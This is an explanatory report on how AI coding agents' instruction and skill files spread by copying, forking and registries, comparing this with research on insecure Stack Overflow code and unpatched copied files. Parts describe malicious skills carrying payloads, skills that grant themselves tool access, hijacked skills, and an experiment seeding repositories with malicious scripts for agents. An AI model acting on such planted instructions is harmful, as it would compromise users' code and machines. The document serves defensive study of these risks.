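# How unsafe agent instructions and configurations spread through copying and forking

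## Agent instruction files and how they are copied

AI coding agents get much of their guidance from plain text files stored with the code they work on. Developers copy these files from one project to another, and a later correction to the original does not change the copies. Suppose a developer publishes a popular rules file for building web services. The developer includes the line "turn off certificate checks when calling other services" to work around a broken test server. A program uses certificate checks to confirm that it has reached the right server, so the line is a mistake outside the test network. Two hundred projects copy the file. A month later, someone points out the problem and the author deletes the line. The 200 copies still contain it, and because their owners have not heard about the correction, the agents in those projects keep writing code that accepts any certificate.

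### Agents and the files they load

An agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Each session starts with an empty context, so the program has to supply any standing guidance as text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write this step as

I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

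where P_sys is the agent's built-in system prompt, P_sr is the text of the skills and rules in the configuration, P_user is the user's request, and ⊕ means joining end to end. The model receives I₀ as a single prompt. The agent then loops, calling the model and acting on the project in turn.

Agent instruction files have different names in different tools. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) lists CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and a rules folder for the Cursor editor, among others. The AGENTS.md project, which maintains a format that many agents share, describes its file as "a README for agents". The file is ordinary Markdown with no required fields, and people typically fill it with setup commands, style conventions and testing instructions. Much of this is generic enough to work unchanged in other projects, which is a good part of why people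 copy it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the working directory and every directory above it when a session starts. It loads a subdirectory's CLAUDE.md later, when the agent first reads or edits another file in that subdirectory. The user does not have to mention any of these files.

These loading rules affect whether repairing a copy works. Claude Code combines all the CLAUDE.md files it finds instead of letting one replace another, and the model may follow either of two conflicting instructions. Correcting a file in a subfolder therefore does not reliably fix the problem while an old copy remains in the folder above. Under the AGENTS.md project's rule, the file nearest to the edited code takes precedence. A large repository can contain many of these files, and the project's site lists 88 in OpenAI's main repository. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md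 only if it finds no CLAUDE.md for the project. A repository may therefore contain a safe CLAUDE.md for one agent and an unsafe AGENTS.md that a colleague's agent still loads.

A skill is a package that extends an agent. According to *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it usually has a SKILL.md file containing metadata followed by instructions, often with scripts and reference files alongside. The agent first loads only the metadata. It loads the full instructions when the task seems to match the skill or the user calls the skill by name, and runs the scripts when it needs them.

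Permission settings work differently because the program itself enforces them. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, require the user's confirmation or deny the action, and the program checks the deny rules first. Anthropic explains that instructions in CLAUDE.md influence what the model attempts but don't change what the program permits. Teams can commit the settings file to the repository, so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same permissions, plugins and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points), though some of these don't take effect until the user marks the folder as trusted. A project's own settings file can't turn on the mode that skips all permission prompts. Copying a settings file can still give an agent permissions that the new owner never considered.

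### Why a sentence can have the effect of code

Instructions in a file take effect only when a model reads them and carries them out with whatever tools the agent has. According to the AGENTS.md project's site, if an AGENTS.md file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them and fix any failures before it finishes. A line such as "run setup.sh before testing" can therefore have much the same result as a build script that calls setup.sh.

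The certificate line in the invented case works less directly. The agent would write the insecure option into each new piece of networking code, for example by adding `verify=False` to a call in Python's requests library. That code stays in the project after somebody deletes the line. Repairing a copy therefore requires both removing the line and finding the code the agent wrote while it was there, and searching instruction files only helps with the first.

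Instructions also have a less certain effect than code. Anthropic says that the model treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", and that it follows short, specific instructions more consistently than vague ones. Zhu and colleagues tested protective instructions by running an agent 1,920 times in repositories seeded with malicious scripts. In a third of the runs, they gave it rules with explicit security directives. The agent warned its user more often in those runs, but the attacks did not clearly succeed less often, so adding a cautionary instruction looks like a poor substitute for deleting an unsafe one.

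Skills are nearly code, so someone who thinks they are copying written advice may be copying a program. A SKILL.md file can contain shell commands, which Claude Code runs and replaces with their output before the model sees the text. Its metadata can also approve tools in advance, so the agent uses them without asking. Anthropic advises people to review a project's skills before trusting the repository, "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access".

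### Flawed and malicious files

An unsafe file is flawed if the harm is a mistake and malicious if it is deliberate. The payload is the part of a malicious file that does the harm. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish negligent developers from malicious authors. They also include attackers who take over a previously harmless skill, for instance by hijacking its owner's account. Intent is hard to judge from the text, and their scanner could not reliably tell deliberate harm from carelessness, so they counted both as vulnerabilities.

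The distinction matters more once repair begins. Someone who wrote a flawed file usually wants it fixed and may publish a correction that others can copy. Someone who wrote a malicious file won't, so people with copies have to hear about the problem from another source, perhaps a registry or a security researcher. They also need to find out what the agent has already done on their machines. After a takeover, people need to know when they copied the file, since copies made earlier are clean. Attackers also copy other people's skills and republish them with a payload added.

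### The routes of copying

A downstream copy is a copy held by someone other than the original's author. The way it was copied largely determines how hard it is to find and correct.

The simplest way to copy an instruction file is to paste its text from a website or another repository into one's own project. Madatha describes rules files as passing between repositories this way, with inconsistent edits and no provenance, meaning no record of where a file came from, which version it was, or who published it. The copy has no link to the original unless the person copying it adds one. In a CLAUDE.md file, a block-level HTML comment can name the source without taking up any of the agent's context, because Claude Code removes these comments before the text reaches the model.

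A fork is a copy of a whole repository that the hosting site records as derived from the original. On GitHub, the fork's page names the original, which GitHub's *Forks* calls the upstream repository. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Syncing a fork*, someone with write access to the fork must press a button or run a command to bring in a correction from the original. If the fork's owner has edited the same lines, the two versions conflict. The website then asks the owner to open a pull request (a proposed change for review), while GitHub's command-line tool stops unless the owner tells it to overwrite the branch. People who have adapted an instruction file to their own project are likely to encounter this conflict.

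Deleting the original public repository or making it private leaves the unsafe file available in its public forks. If the owner deletes the repository, an active public fork becomes the new upstream for the rest. If the owner makes it private, the public forks stay public in a separate network. In both cases, the forks can no longer get the author's correction from the original repository.

Creating a repository from a template is more like pasting files than forking. The new repository has the same folders and files as the template, but it starts with a single commit (one saved change), while a fork inherits the whole history. GitHub's *Creating a repository from a template* describes the histories of the template and the new repository as unrelated, so nobody can merge changes between them. If a team starts every project from one template, all of the projects get the same instruction file,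 and correcting it later means editing each project separately.

Registries, which are public catalogues where people find and install skills, come closest to ordinary software distribution. ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, keeps an owner, source attribution and one or more versions for each listing. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes each published version as immutable, so an author corrects a skill by publishing a new version beside the old one. OpenClaw also records where it got each skill, so a later update can look up the same package. Another catalogue, skills.sh, lists public skills that people install through a command-line tool. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, every listing shows the source repository. The tool records what it has installed in a lock file. According to the tool's documentation on Mintlify, this file includes each skill's source repository,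 the path within it, a hash of the skill's folder and the times of installation and update. The tool reads the file when the user asks it to check for updates.

Such a link works only as long as the record stays with the skill. The lock file for skills installed across a whole machine sits in the user's home directory, apart from the skills themselves. If the user copies a skill's folder into a shared project, colleagues receive the skill without the record. A record can also be incomplete. Astro's *lockfile* documents a format for another installer, with one line per skill that gives its source, version and hash, and whether it is pinned or updates automatically. In the sample file, a skill that came from a local folder has dashes for the version and hash. If that folder was originally copied from somewhere else, the lock file does not record where.

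Some accounts and sites collect other people's skills and republish them, which adds a step between the author and the user. The same skill can appear under several names, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, because people rename accounts, reorganise repositories or gather skills from several repositories into one. Vercel merges the install counts of entries that it recognises as the same skill, but people who installed a collector's copy still have the collector's repository as their recorded source. A correction by the author reaches them only if the collector picks it up first. OpenClaw asks outside catalogues that use its data to link back to the original ClawHub listing, so users can trace a skill if the catalogue complies. Links to a skill's source can also stop working. Liu and colleagues crawled two marketplaces that gather skills from public repositories,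 and thousands of the listings led to repositories that no longer existed.

Finally, an agent may write the file itself. Claude Code has a command that examines a project and drafts a CLAUDE.md from the build commands and conventions it finds. If the project's code already skips certificate checks, the draft could record this as a convention for the agent to follow. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes a command for the Hermes agent that writes a new SKILL.md from a folder or web page. Unsafe advice on the page could pass into the skill in different words. Unless the agent notes its source, the skill will contain no link to the page, and the wording may differ too much for anyone to match the two.

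### Copying compared with depending

Programmers have long had a way to reuse other people's work without copying it by hand. A project lists the packages it depends on in a manifest, such as the package.json file of a JavaScript project, and a package manager fetches them from their source. When a maintainer fixes a fault in a package, they release a new version. Someone still has to update each project to that version, and many projects deliberately stay on an older one, but anyone can search manifests to find the projects that list the faulty version.

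Madatha calls copied agent configurations "undeclared shared components". Many projects rely on the same text, as they would on a package, but no manifest lists it. A skill with a lock file is close to a declared dependency, while a pasted rules file has no lock file or update mechanism. One advantage is that an attacker who takes over the original cannot send a payload to pasted copies, whereas a skill that updates automatically may fetch it.

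People can avoid making copies within one machine or organisation. Claude Code follows symbolic links, which are pointers from one place on a disk to another, so several projects can share one set of rules. An organisation can also deploy one centrally managed CLAUDE.md to all its machines. Neither method covers rules files that people outside the organisation find online and copy.

### Clones, hashes and retention

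In research on copied code, a clone is a file identical or closely similar to another, whether or not anyone recorded that it was copied. (In Git, the version-control program, a clone is a local copy of a whole repository.) A fork is a repository recorded as a copy of another, but its instruction file is no longer a clone of the original once the fork's owner has rewritten it. Two strangers who pasted their instruction files from the same blog post have clones of each other's files, even though neither forked the other's repository.

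To find identical files, researchers compare content hashes. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any byte changes. Madatha uses the standard SHA-256 method, as do Liu and colleagues. Comparing hashes is fast and unambiguous, but it misses every edited copy, even when the edit makes no difference to the agent. For example, adding an HTML comment to a CLAUDE.md file changes its hash, but Claude Code still passes exactly the same instructions to the model.

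Retention is the share of copies that still contain the unsafe part of the original. If 150 of the 200 projects in the invented case still have the certificate line six months after the correction, retention is 75%. A heavily edited copy may keep the line while a nearly identical one lacks it, so measuring retention requires searching for the line itself as well as for similar files. Both numbers include only copies that somebody has found. They leave out copies in private repositories and on people's laptops, where retention could be higher or lower.

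## What the spread of insecure Stack Overflow code shows

Researchers measured copied code long before agents had instruction files. Much of what they know comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where programmers post short pieces of code, called snippets. People copy snippets much as they copy rules files, usually without noting the source. The site shows visitors only the latest version of a post but keeps every earlier version with its date. Researchers can therefore compare a copy with both the unsafe version and the corrected one, which would be hard with a rules file pasted from a blog.

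### Insecure code in Android apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, looked for Stack Overflow code in free Android apps. From a March 2016 copy of the site, they took the Android snippets that used a security library, for instance to encrypt data or check a certificate. They labelled 1,360 of these by hand as secure or insecure and used them to train a program, called a classifier, to tell the two apart. The classifier then marked 1,161 of all 3,834 distinct snippets (30%) as insecure. In tests on labelled snippets held back from training, it missed more than a quarter of the insecure ones, so the real number may be higher.

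Apps reach users in compiled form, so the researchers couldn't search them for the text of a snippet. Instead, they converted both apps and snippets into graphs of how data passes between instructions. A match required a graph similarity of at least 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the constants and the names of the security functions had to be identical. This method can recognise a copy even if the developer has reordered some lines or added new ones.

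The team examined 1,305,820 apps it had downloaded between October 2015 and May 2016. Of these, 196,403 (15%) contained at least one insecure snippet.

Most of the affected apps contain the same snippet, which Fischer and colleagues found in 180,388 apps. It replaces Android's certificate check with methods that do nothing, so the app accepts any certificate, as does the code that agents write under the invented rules file in the previous section. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those examined.

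The most common snippet is also the weakest evidence of copying. Its methods are empty, so there was no graph to compare, and the researchers matched it by three method names. Java prescribes those names, so a developer who turned off the check without visiting Stack Overflow would have written the same thing. The 180,388 matches are therefore good evidence that the apps contained an unsafe pattern, but little evidence of where it came from. Short, generic lines in an instruction file are hard to trace for the same reason, and searching for a distinctive passage will work better.

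### Vulnerable answers that GitHub files link to

Some developers do record their source by putting a link to the Stack Overflow post in a comment beside the code. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) started from these links. The team used the September 2018 release of SOTorrent, a public dataset of every version of every snippet on the site, to find 1,325 answers with C++ code that files on GitHub linked to. These answers contained 72,483 snippets, counting older versions, but removing duplicates left only 2,056 to read.

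Three reviewers spent 868 hours on the first round. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. After discussion and a second, stricter round, the team settled on 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers. One of these answers, with more than 174,000 views, gives a function that generates a random string. The function can write one character past the end of the space set aside for the string, which may corrupt memory or crash the program. Two comments under the answer had already pointed to problems in the code.

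GitHub files contained 2,859 links to the 69 answers. The paper's abstract describes this as 2,859 projects that reused the vulnerable code, which goes further than the data. A link shows that a developer consulted the answer, but the developer may have copied a safe version or rewritten the code. The team therefore chose a sequence of keywords for each vulnerable version and searched the linked files for it. They confirmed the vulnerable code in only 4 of the 1,539 files linked to answers with an endless-loop fault, but in 141 of the 151 files linked to answers with an error in handling special characters.

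A keyword search can find files that need repair, but when someone checks the repair, a file's absence from the results is poor evidence that it is safe. Verdi and colleagues tested the keyword search on 296 files that they had also reviewed by hand. It flagged 223 of the 257 vulnerable files, but 34 of the 44 files it passed as clean were vulnerable. A wrong "clean" result is more likely when most of the sample is vulnerable, as it was here and as it would be straight after a failed repair.

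The search flagged 287 of the linked files. The reviewers found that developers had fixed the fault in 34 and left it in the other 253 (88%). The share for all copies is probably lower, because the search would tend to miss files where someone had removed the code altogether.

The team then used a script to open public issues in the affected projects. Each issue described the fault, a possible attack and a way to fix it. Most owners didn't answer. The team reports 15 responses to 174 issues, although the paper elsewhere gives the number of issues as 117.

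### Copies that missed later corrections

*Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution* (Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether corrections reach copies. It compares the history of snippets with the history of projects. The team took 1.5 million snippets in Java, C, Python and JavaScript from the December 2020 release of SOTorrent, keeping only those with at least one edit and at least ten lines in every version. They compared all 3.5 million versions with the code in 11,479 popular GitHub projects, excluding forks, retired projects and teaching material.

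The researchers first ran clone-detection tools. The tool for Python and JavaScript accepted only exact copies, while the one for Java and C also accepted slightly edited ones. They tested the second tool on Java files that credited a Stack Overflow answer. Of the matches it reported, 98% were real (its precision), but it found only 60% of the known copies (its recall), so the study missed many copies.

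The next problem was that Stack Overflow users repeat one another's code. On average, a matching section of a project file resembled three snippets and between six and seven versions. To choose one version, the team applied seven filters in order:

1. If the developer credited a post, keep only snippets from that post.
2. Discard snippets that appeared after the code entered the project.
3. Among versions of the same snippet, keep the closest match, or the newest if several are equally close.
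4. Among different snippets, keep the closest match.
5. Prefer answers to questions.
6. Prefer the more popular post, giving priority to snippets with the same number of lines as the copy.
7. Settle any remaining tie by taking the accepted answer or the newest post.

Choosing the newest version in a tie is cautious because it makes a copy less likely to count as outdated. To check the method, the researchers switched off the first filter and ran the others on 315 copies with a credited source. The filters picked a credited post in 304 cases, or 96.5%. This suggests that they usually find the right post, but the test didn't check whether they find the right version, which determines whether a copy is outdated. Two of the paper's peer reviewers also still had doubts about copies without a credit.

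A copy counted as outdated if Stack Overflow had a newer version. The team found 2,405 outdated versions (about half of the versions in use) in 2,109 projects, or 18% of all the projects they searched. They also checked the projects' histories and found no case where anyone had replaced a copied snippet with a newer version from the site.

Most edits on Stack Overflow have nothing to do with security, so an outdated copy is often harmless. Jallow and colleagues searched comments and edit descriptions for security terms, then read the results by hand. They found 26 posts with a fix for a bug or vulnerability that was missing from 43 projects. In the paper's list of those projects, 27 have a recognised type of security weakness and 16 have an ordinary bug, but the paper's text gives 38 for the first group. The researchers treat 43 as a lower bound, partly because their method cannot detect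 a fix that nobody described.

One of these copies was in Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine. In January 2012 a developer added code that matched a Stack Overflow answer on formatting XML, a common data format. Years later, a commenter pointed out that the code could let an attacker read confidential data, and in March 2021 someone corrected the answer. Lucene-Solr still had the old version when the researchers examined it.

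The team reconstructed 29 cases in which a comment had raised the security problem. In 17 of them, the first warning appeared after the code was added to the project, on average 2.9 years later, so no check at the time of copying could have found it. In the other 12, the warning had already been on the page for more than a year on average when the developer added the code.

Thirteen of the 43 projects missed the fix even though they linked to the relevant Stack Overflow post. Naming the source in a CLAUDE.md file would presumably not help either, unless a person or program regularly checks the source for changes.

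Maintainers usually fixed the problem once they were told about it. The team sent 51 notices and reports that 33 of the 43 projects provided a fix. That is far better than the 15 responses Verdi and colleagues received, but these projects were popular and mostly active, and many of the notices went directly to a maintainer or a security mailing list. The comparison therefore can't show how much the form of the notice mattered.

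### What the fork counts add

The 43 projects had an average of 1,085 forks each and a median of 464. The average is high because one project, the business software Odoo, had 16,121 forks, about a third of the total. The fault in Odoo was an ordinary bug.

Forks increase exposure because they copy any unsafe code in the project at the time and, as with instruction files, don't automatically receive later fixes. The maintainers who responded to Jallow and colleagues could therefore have fixed their own projects while thousands of unsafe copies remained elsewhere.

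The researchers counted forks without looking inside them, so it is unknown whether the forks contain the unsafe code. Some people may have forked a project before the code was added. Others may have removed it, or forked the project only to propose a change and never run the program. The list of 43 also includes the source code of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices used for attacks, which has 3,362 forks and where a missing fix is mainly a problem for whoever operates the network. A fork count is best read as the number of places to look for unsafe code. Studies of copying between repositories can give more information about what those places contain.

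### Why developers copy insecure code and leave it there

Programmers go to Stack Overflow for working code, and insecure code often works. Jallow and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 54 developers different sources of information for a security task. Developers who used Stack Overflow tended to write code that worked better but was less secure than code from those who used books or official documentation.

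Votes and comments on the site did little to counter this. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure answers with a security warning had an average score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without one. Snippets with warnings also turned up in more apps. Popularity probably explains both findings, since posts with more readers get more copying and more criticism. Still, many people evidently used the code despite a warning below it. Install counts in a skill registry deserve similar caution, because they don't show whether anyone checked the skill.

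There is less evidence on why people leave bad copies in place. Jallow and colleagues point to interviews with web developers who used outdated JavaScript libraries. Some feared that an update would break their program, some saw no need to update, and some didn't know that an update existed. Not knowing is likely to matter more for pasted code, because no package manager announces a new version. Of the 15 owners who answered Verdi and colleagues, 14 said that automatic checks of forum code would be useful. Seven asked for warnings in the browser and seven for automatic emails. People who reply to a security report are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it.

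### How later edits change the results

Counts of unsafe snippets on Stack Overflow can go out of date because people keep editing the site. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier studies on newer data, and four produced significantly different results. (The abstract of Jallow's doctoral thesis, *Impact of Knowledge-Sharing Platforms on Software Security and Academic Research* (2025), says that all six did, but the paper describes two as stable.) The two studies with stable results, both by Fischer and colleagues, concerned the misuse of encryption functions in Java. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few people have the expertise to notice and fix such mistakes.

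The other results changed in different directions. In a study of Python code, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% in the 2018 data to 4.9% in the 2022 data. In a study of C and C++ code, the number of snippets with weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254, while the number of snippets long enough to examine grew by only about 30%. Some of that rise may come from changes in the tools, because Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the program that detects weaknesses and had to drop one of the original filters when the version used by the first team was no longer available.

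Tools that detect insecure snippets can also become unreliable. Dicos, which uses a snippet's edits and comments, had a precision of 91% in its original evaluation. Jallow and Bugiel measured 11% on data from two years later. They attribute the drop to changes on Stack Overflow, but that may not fully explain it. When they ran the published tool on the original data, it reported 26,550 insecure posts, more than twice the 12,458 reported in the Dicos paper.

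A count of unsafe instruction files could fall after a repair campaign for the same two reasons. People may have fixed their copies, or the detector may have stopped recognising unsafe ones. Keeping the original files and running the same version of the detector on the old and new sets would at least rule out a change in the tool. Checking a fresh sample by hand would show whether the detector's precision had dropped.

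### The order of copying and actual harm

These studies provide much stronger evidence about whether unsafe code was present and whether projects missed later fixes than about who copied from whom. Fischer and colleagues matched code in apps to Stack Overflow posts without requiring the post to be older than the app. Nearly all the apps with insecure certificate handling matched code from a question, where people often post their own programs and ask what is wrong, so some of that code may have been copied from an app to Stack Overflow. The researchers accept that they can't fully prove where the snippets came from, but think Stack Overflow is the likely source because it is so popular and because snippets with more views appeared in more apps.

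Jallow and colleagues excluded posts that were newer than the project's code. This rules out direct copying from the project to the post, but the code in both could still have come from a third source, such as a tutorial. The origin makes little difference to someone repairing one project, who has to remove the unsafe code anyway, but it matters more to someone looking for the remaining copies. If the source is a tutorial, people will go on copying from it even after someone corrects the Stack Overflow answer.

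None of the three teams measured how often attackers exploited the code they found. A vulnerable function is dangerous only if an attacker can reach it, for example by controlling the data it processes. Six of the owners who replied to Verdi and colleagues raised this point about their own programs. The faults also vary widely in severity. Accepting any certificate lets someone on the same network impersonate a server, while some of the faults in the 43 projects only produced wrong results. Measuring the harm would have required records of real attacks, which comparing source code does not produce.

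## What cloned and forked repositories show about missing fixes

Snippets are short and developers often rework them, so the Stack Overflow studies had trouble showing where they came from. Whole files are easier to trace, because people often copy them unchanged and two long files are unlikely to match by chance. Researchers can start from a project that fixed a vulnerability and look for other projects that still have the old file. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, define an orphan vulnerability as a flaw that remains in copied code after someone has fixed it in another project.

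### Why the fix stays in one repository

A fix reaches a copied source file only if someone in the project that copied it brings the fix in, as with pasted rules files and forks. If a developer pasted the file in years ago, the current maintainers may not know it came from elsewhere.

Many projects rely on tools such as GitHub's Dependabot to warn them about vulnerable code. Dependabot checks only the packages listed in a project's manifest, so it misses copied files. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus looked at GitHub projects with a vulnerable copy of an image library. Dependabot had not reported the library in any of them, though it was clearly running in several, where it had reported other problems. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy of code from the compression library zlib that stayed unpatched in another project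 for nearly nine years.

Forks keep the original's history, so a vulnerability database could in principle cover them, but OSV, a public vulnerability database, examines only the repository named in the vulnerability report. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the resulting gap with QEMU, a program that emulates computers, and PANDA, a fork of it for analysing software. QEMU's first Git commit already contained a serious flaw. PANDA's developers worked separately for over a decade and rarely incorporated QEMU's changes. After QEMU's developers fixed the flaw, OSV could mark all the earlier QEMU commits as vulnerable, including those that PANDA shares. But PANDA's own later commits aren't in QEMU's repository, so anyone who looked up the current version of PANDA would have found no warning.

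### One libpng file from its fix to its copies

Libpng is a library for reading PNG images, and many projects keep a copy of its whole source code. In August 2017, its developers fixed a critical flaw in the file pngpread.c. About three and a half years later, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus looked for the copies in three steps:

1. They followed the file's history backwards from the fix and found 951 older versions, which they treated as vulnerable. They also found 964 newer versions, which they presumed to be fixed.
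2. They used the content hash of each older version to search World of Code, a research collection of nearly all public Git repositories, for every project that had ever contained an identical file.
3. They compared the newest version of the file in each project with both lists.

The old file was still in 63,441 projects, while only 458 had one of the fixed versions. Another 28,376 had deleted the file. The remaining 20,274 had a version on neither list, so the search could not show whether it was safe.

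To examine individual copies, the researchers set aside forks, duplicates and projects with no commit in the previous 18 months. They drew 88 projects at random from the 1,457 that were left. Six of these had fixed or deleted the file since World of Code last collected their code, and the other 82 still had the flaw. The team sent all 82 a patch and waited up to two weeks. Seven maintainers accepted it and one updated libpng. Two replied that they would keep the vulnerable code, and nobody answered for the other 72. The two refusals show that a copy can miss a fix even when its maintainer knows about it. (*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes an attempt to get one type of flaw repaired across GitHub.)

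The results for other flaws were very different. Seven years after the fix for Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, the researchers found the vulnerable file in 121 projects and a fixed version in 3,156. For another OpenSSL flaw that had only recently been fixed, they found 1,614 vulnerable projects and 11 fixed ones. Heartbleed was older and far better known, and four case studies are too few to separate the effects of time and publicity.

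### Copies across public repositories

*DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) measured how common duplicate files are, whether or not they contain a flaw. It covered 428 million Java, C++, Python and JavaScript files from 4.5 million GitHub projects that were not forks. Only 85 million of the files were distinct, about one in five. In the slides for *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, Lopes calculates that comparing every pair of the JavaScript files alone would take almost 22 million years, at ten milliseconds a pair. The method in the slides instead reduces each file to a list of its words and symbols, with a count of each.

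The news site Fudzilla (2017) reported that *DéjàVu*, a study of code duplication on GitHub, found that 6% of JavaScript files were distinct, compared with 60% of Java files. It also quoted the study's finding that much of this copying bypasses GitHub's fork mechanism, so someone who checks only a repository's listed forks will miss many copies. The study did not examine whether the copies had received any fixes.

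Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023), in *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*, looked for copies of 3,615 files with a known vulnerability and a known fix. They used the same hash comparison as in the libpng case but grouped related repositories, which removed most forks. Other projects had copied 3,014 of the files, producing 3,044,644 copies in about 719,000 projects. The projects had never changed the vulnerable file in 94.4% of these copies. They had installed the original's fixed version in 3.3% and changed the file in some other way in 2.3%.

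Package managers had downloaded 67% of the copied JavaScript files, which developers then committed along with their own code. The study left out projects that had since deleted the vulnerable file. Deletion also removes the flaw, and in the libpng case it was far more common than installing the fixed version, so the 3.3% figure understates how many copies became safe.

He et al. found that a much higher share of copies had been repaired. Of 17,314 commits in which someone copied a vulnerable file, they estimated that between 47% and 84% were later repaired. The lower limit includes only cases where the exact fixed file later appears in the project, while the upper limit includes any later edit that replaces the vulnerable version. Even the lower limit is about 14 times the figure from Reid, Rahkema and Walden, although both teams searched World of Code. The teams started from different sets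 of vulnerabilities, and He et al. counted commits while Reid, Rahkema and Walden counted surviving files, so neither study's results can safely be applied to another kind of file.

### Old code in operating-system distributions

Debian and Ubuntu are operating systems assembled from thousands of separately written programs, many of which contain code copied from others. *ReDeBug* (Jang, Agrawal and Brumley, 2012) searched 2.1 billion lines of code from Debian, Ubuntu, the Linux kernel and the hosting site SourceForge for places that had missed any of 376 security patches.

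The tool takes the lines that a patch removes or changes, plus a few lines on either side. It removes comments and extra spaces, converts the text to lowercase, and splits it into overlapping runs of four tokens (roughly four lines). It reports a file only if every run from the old code appears there. A match therefore shows that the file contains a copy of the old code and lacks the fix, even if the rest of the file is different. One patch for Expat, a program that reads XML, changed the condition `ptr != end` to `ptr < end`. The old condition was still in 386 other places.

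The tool found 15,546 unpatched copies. It searches only for the old code, so it can't show what share of all copies remained unpatched. Of 1,838 unpatched copies in the Debian and Ubuntu versions the researchers collected in early 2011, 1,379 (75%) remained in the newer versions they collected that November. Some of the code they collected in early 2011 still lacked a patch from 2001.

### Fixes that don't reach forks or branches

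Lefeuvre and colleagues checked forks on a much larger scale. They used Software Heritage, a public archive that links repositories through shared commits, and treated any two repositories with a commit in common as forks of each other. For each vulnerability, they started at the commit that introduced it and followed every line of development from there. They counted a commit as patched if it was the fix or descended from it.

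The researchers started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and found 2.2 million forks with at least one apparently vulnerable commit of their own. In 1.7 million of these (78%), the latest version of at least one branch still appeared to lack a fix. To check this, they selected serious vulnerabilities in popular, recently active forks, removed cases where a developer had copied the patch by hand, and read the code for 195 combinations of fork and vulnerability. The fix was missing in 135 (69%), and the other 60 had an equivalent repair. One fork supplied 100 of the combinations, and without it and another outlier, the share with a missing fix falls to 60%. If the hand-copied patches had not been removed, only 41% of the reports would have been correct, so the 1.7 million forks are better treated as candidates for checking.

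*Mind the Gap* (2026), a second study, had a similar rate of confirmation in forks that had continued to develop on their own. It manually confirmed a potential vulnerability in 83 of 153 security-related cases (54%) and produced 35 working attack demonstrations.

*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers the files most like agent instructions. A workflow is a text file that tells GitHub which commands to run when, for example, someone changes the code. The study looked at copies of workflows within the same repository, where projects often keep separate branches for older releases. The researchers used a security scanner to find 69,865 fixes on projects' main branches, then scanned the same files on the release branches. In a hand-checked sample, 97% of the scanner's findings were correct, and it missed about 1% of the weaknesses.

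Of the 303,299 release branches that had the workflow file, 224,392 (74%) still had the weakness. These branches belong to the same project as the fix, so not knowing where the file came from is unlikely to be the main reason they went unfixed. Changes to the copies were part of the difficulty. In 60.5% of the unfixed branches, the part of the file that the fix had altered no longer existed in the same place. When the researchers applied the original edit word for word to 12,000 unfixed files, it worked in only 18% of them. Owners who have adapted an instruction file may also need a correction written for their version.

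### Dormant, unused and differently repaired copies

Counting every old file as a current risk exaggerates the problem, because many of the projects are inactive or are forks of one another. Of the 121 projects with the Heartbleed file, 113 had been inactive since before the fix came out in 2014. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus reduced the 1,614 projects with the newer OpenSSL flaw to 132 by grouping forks together, and only 64 of those had a commit in the previous 18 months. In the larger study by Reid, Rahkema and Walden, half of the projects had been active for only one month.

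Dormant copies still matter because people can go on copying from them, and because a dormant repository with an unsafe instruction file becomes dangerous again when someone opens it with an agent. Active copies may also be unfixed. Ma and colleagues found the weakness in 46% to 50% of the release branches with recent commits, about the same as the 47% for all release branches (including those without the workflow file).

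Other copies sit in code that never runs. Jang and colleagues examined 1,354 unpatched copies in Debian packages and found that 61% were in code that the build process included. Even in that code, an attacker might have no way to reach the flaw. Developers had confirmed 145 real bugs from the team's reports by the time of publication. Similarly, an unsafe AGENTS.md in a folder of old examples has no effect unless an agent works there.

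Hash comparisons can also miss repairs that people made in their own way. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus opened ten of the 20,274 libpng copies that matched neither list and found that eight no longer had the flaw. The sample was small and not random, but if it was typical, about 16,000 projects had fixed the flaw with a version on neither list, compared with the 458 counted as fixed. A hash comparison would also miss owners who reworded the certificate line from the invented rules file instead of copying the author's correction.

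Two other errors affect the counts in opposite directions. The libpng search and the larger study may have counted too many copies as vulnerable, because both included every version before the fix and the oldest versions may predate the flaw. Hash comparisons miss edited copies, so *Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024) suggests that copying may be more common than its count shows.

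### Copies per original, share repaired and time to repair

These studies provide three quantities for estimating how far an unsafe file has spread, though no study measures all three without gaps.

| Study | Copies per original | Share still unfixed | Median time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid, Rahkema and Walden | 1,010 files on average | 94% unchanged | Under 80 days |
| He and colleagues | Not given | 16% to 53% | 640 days |
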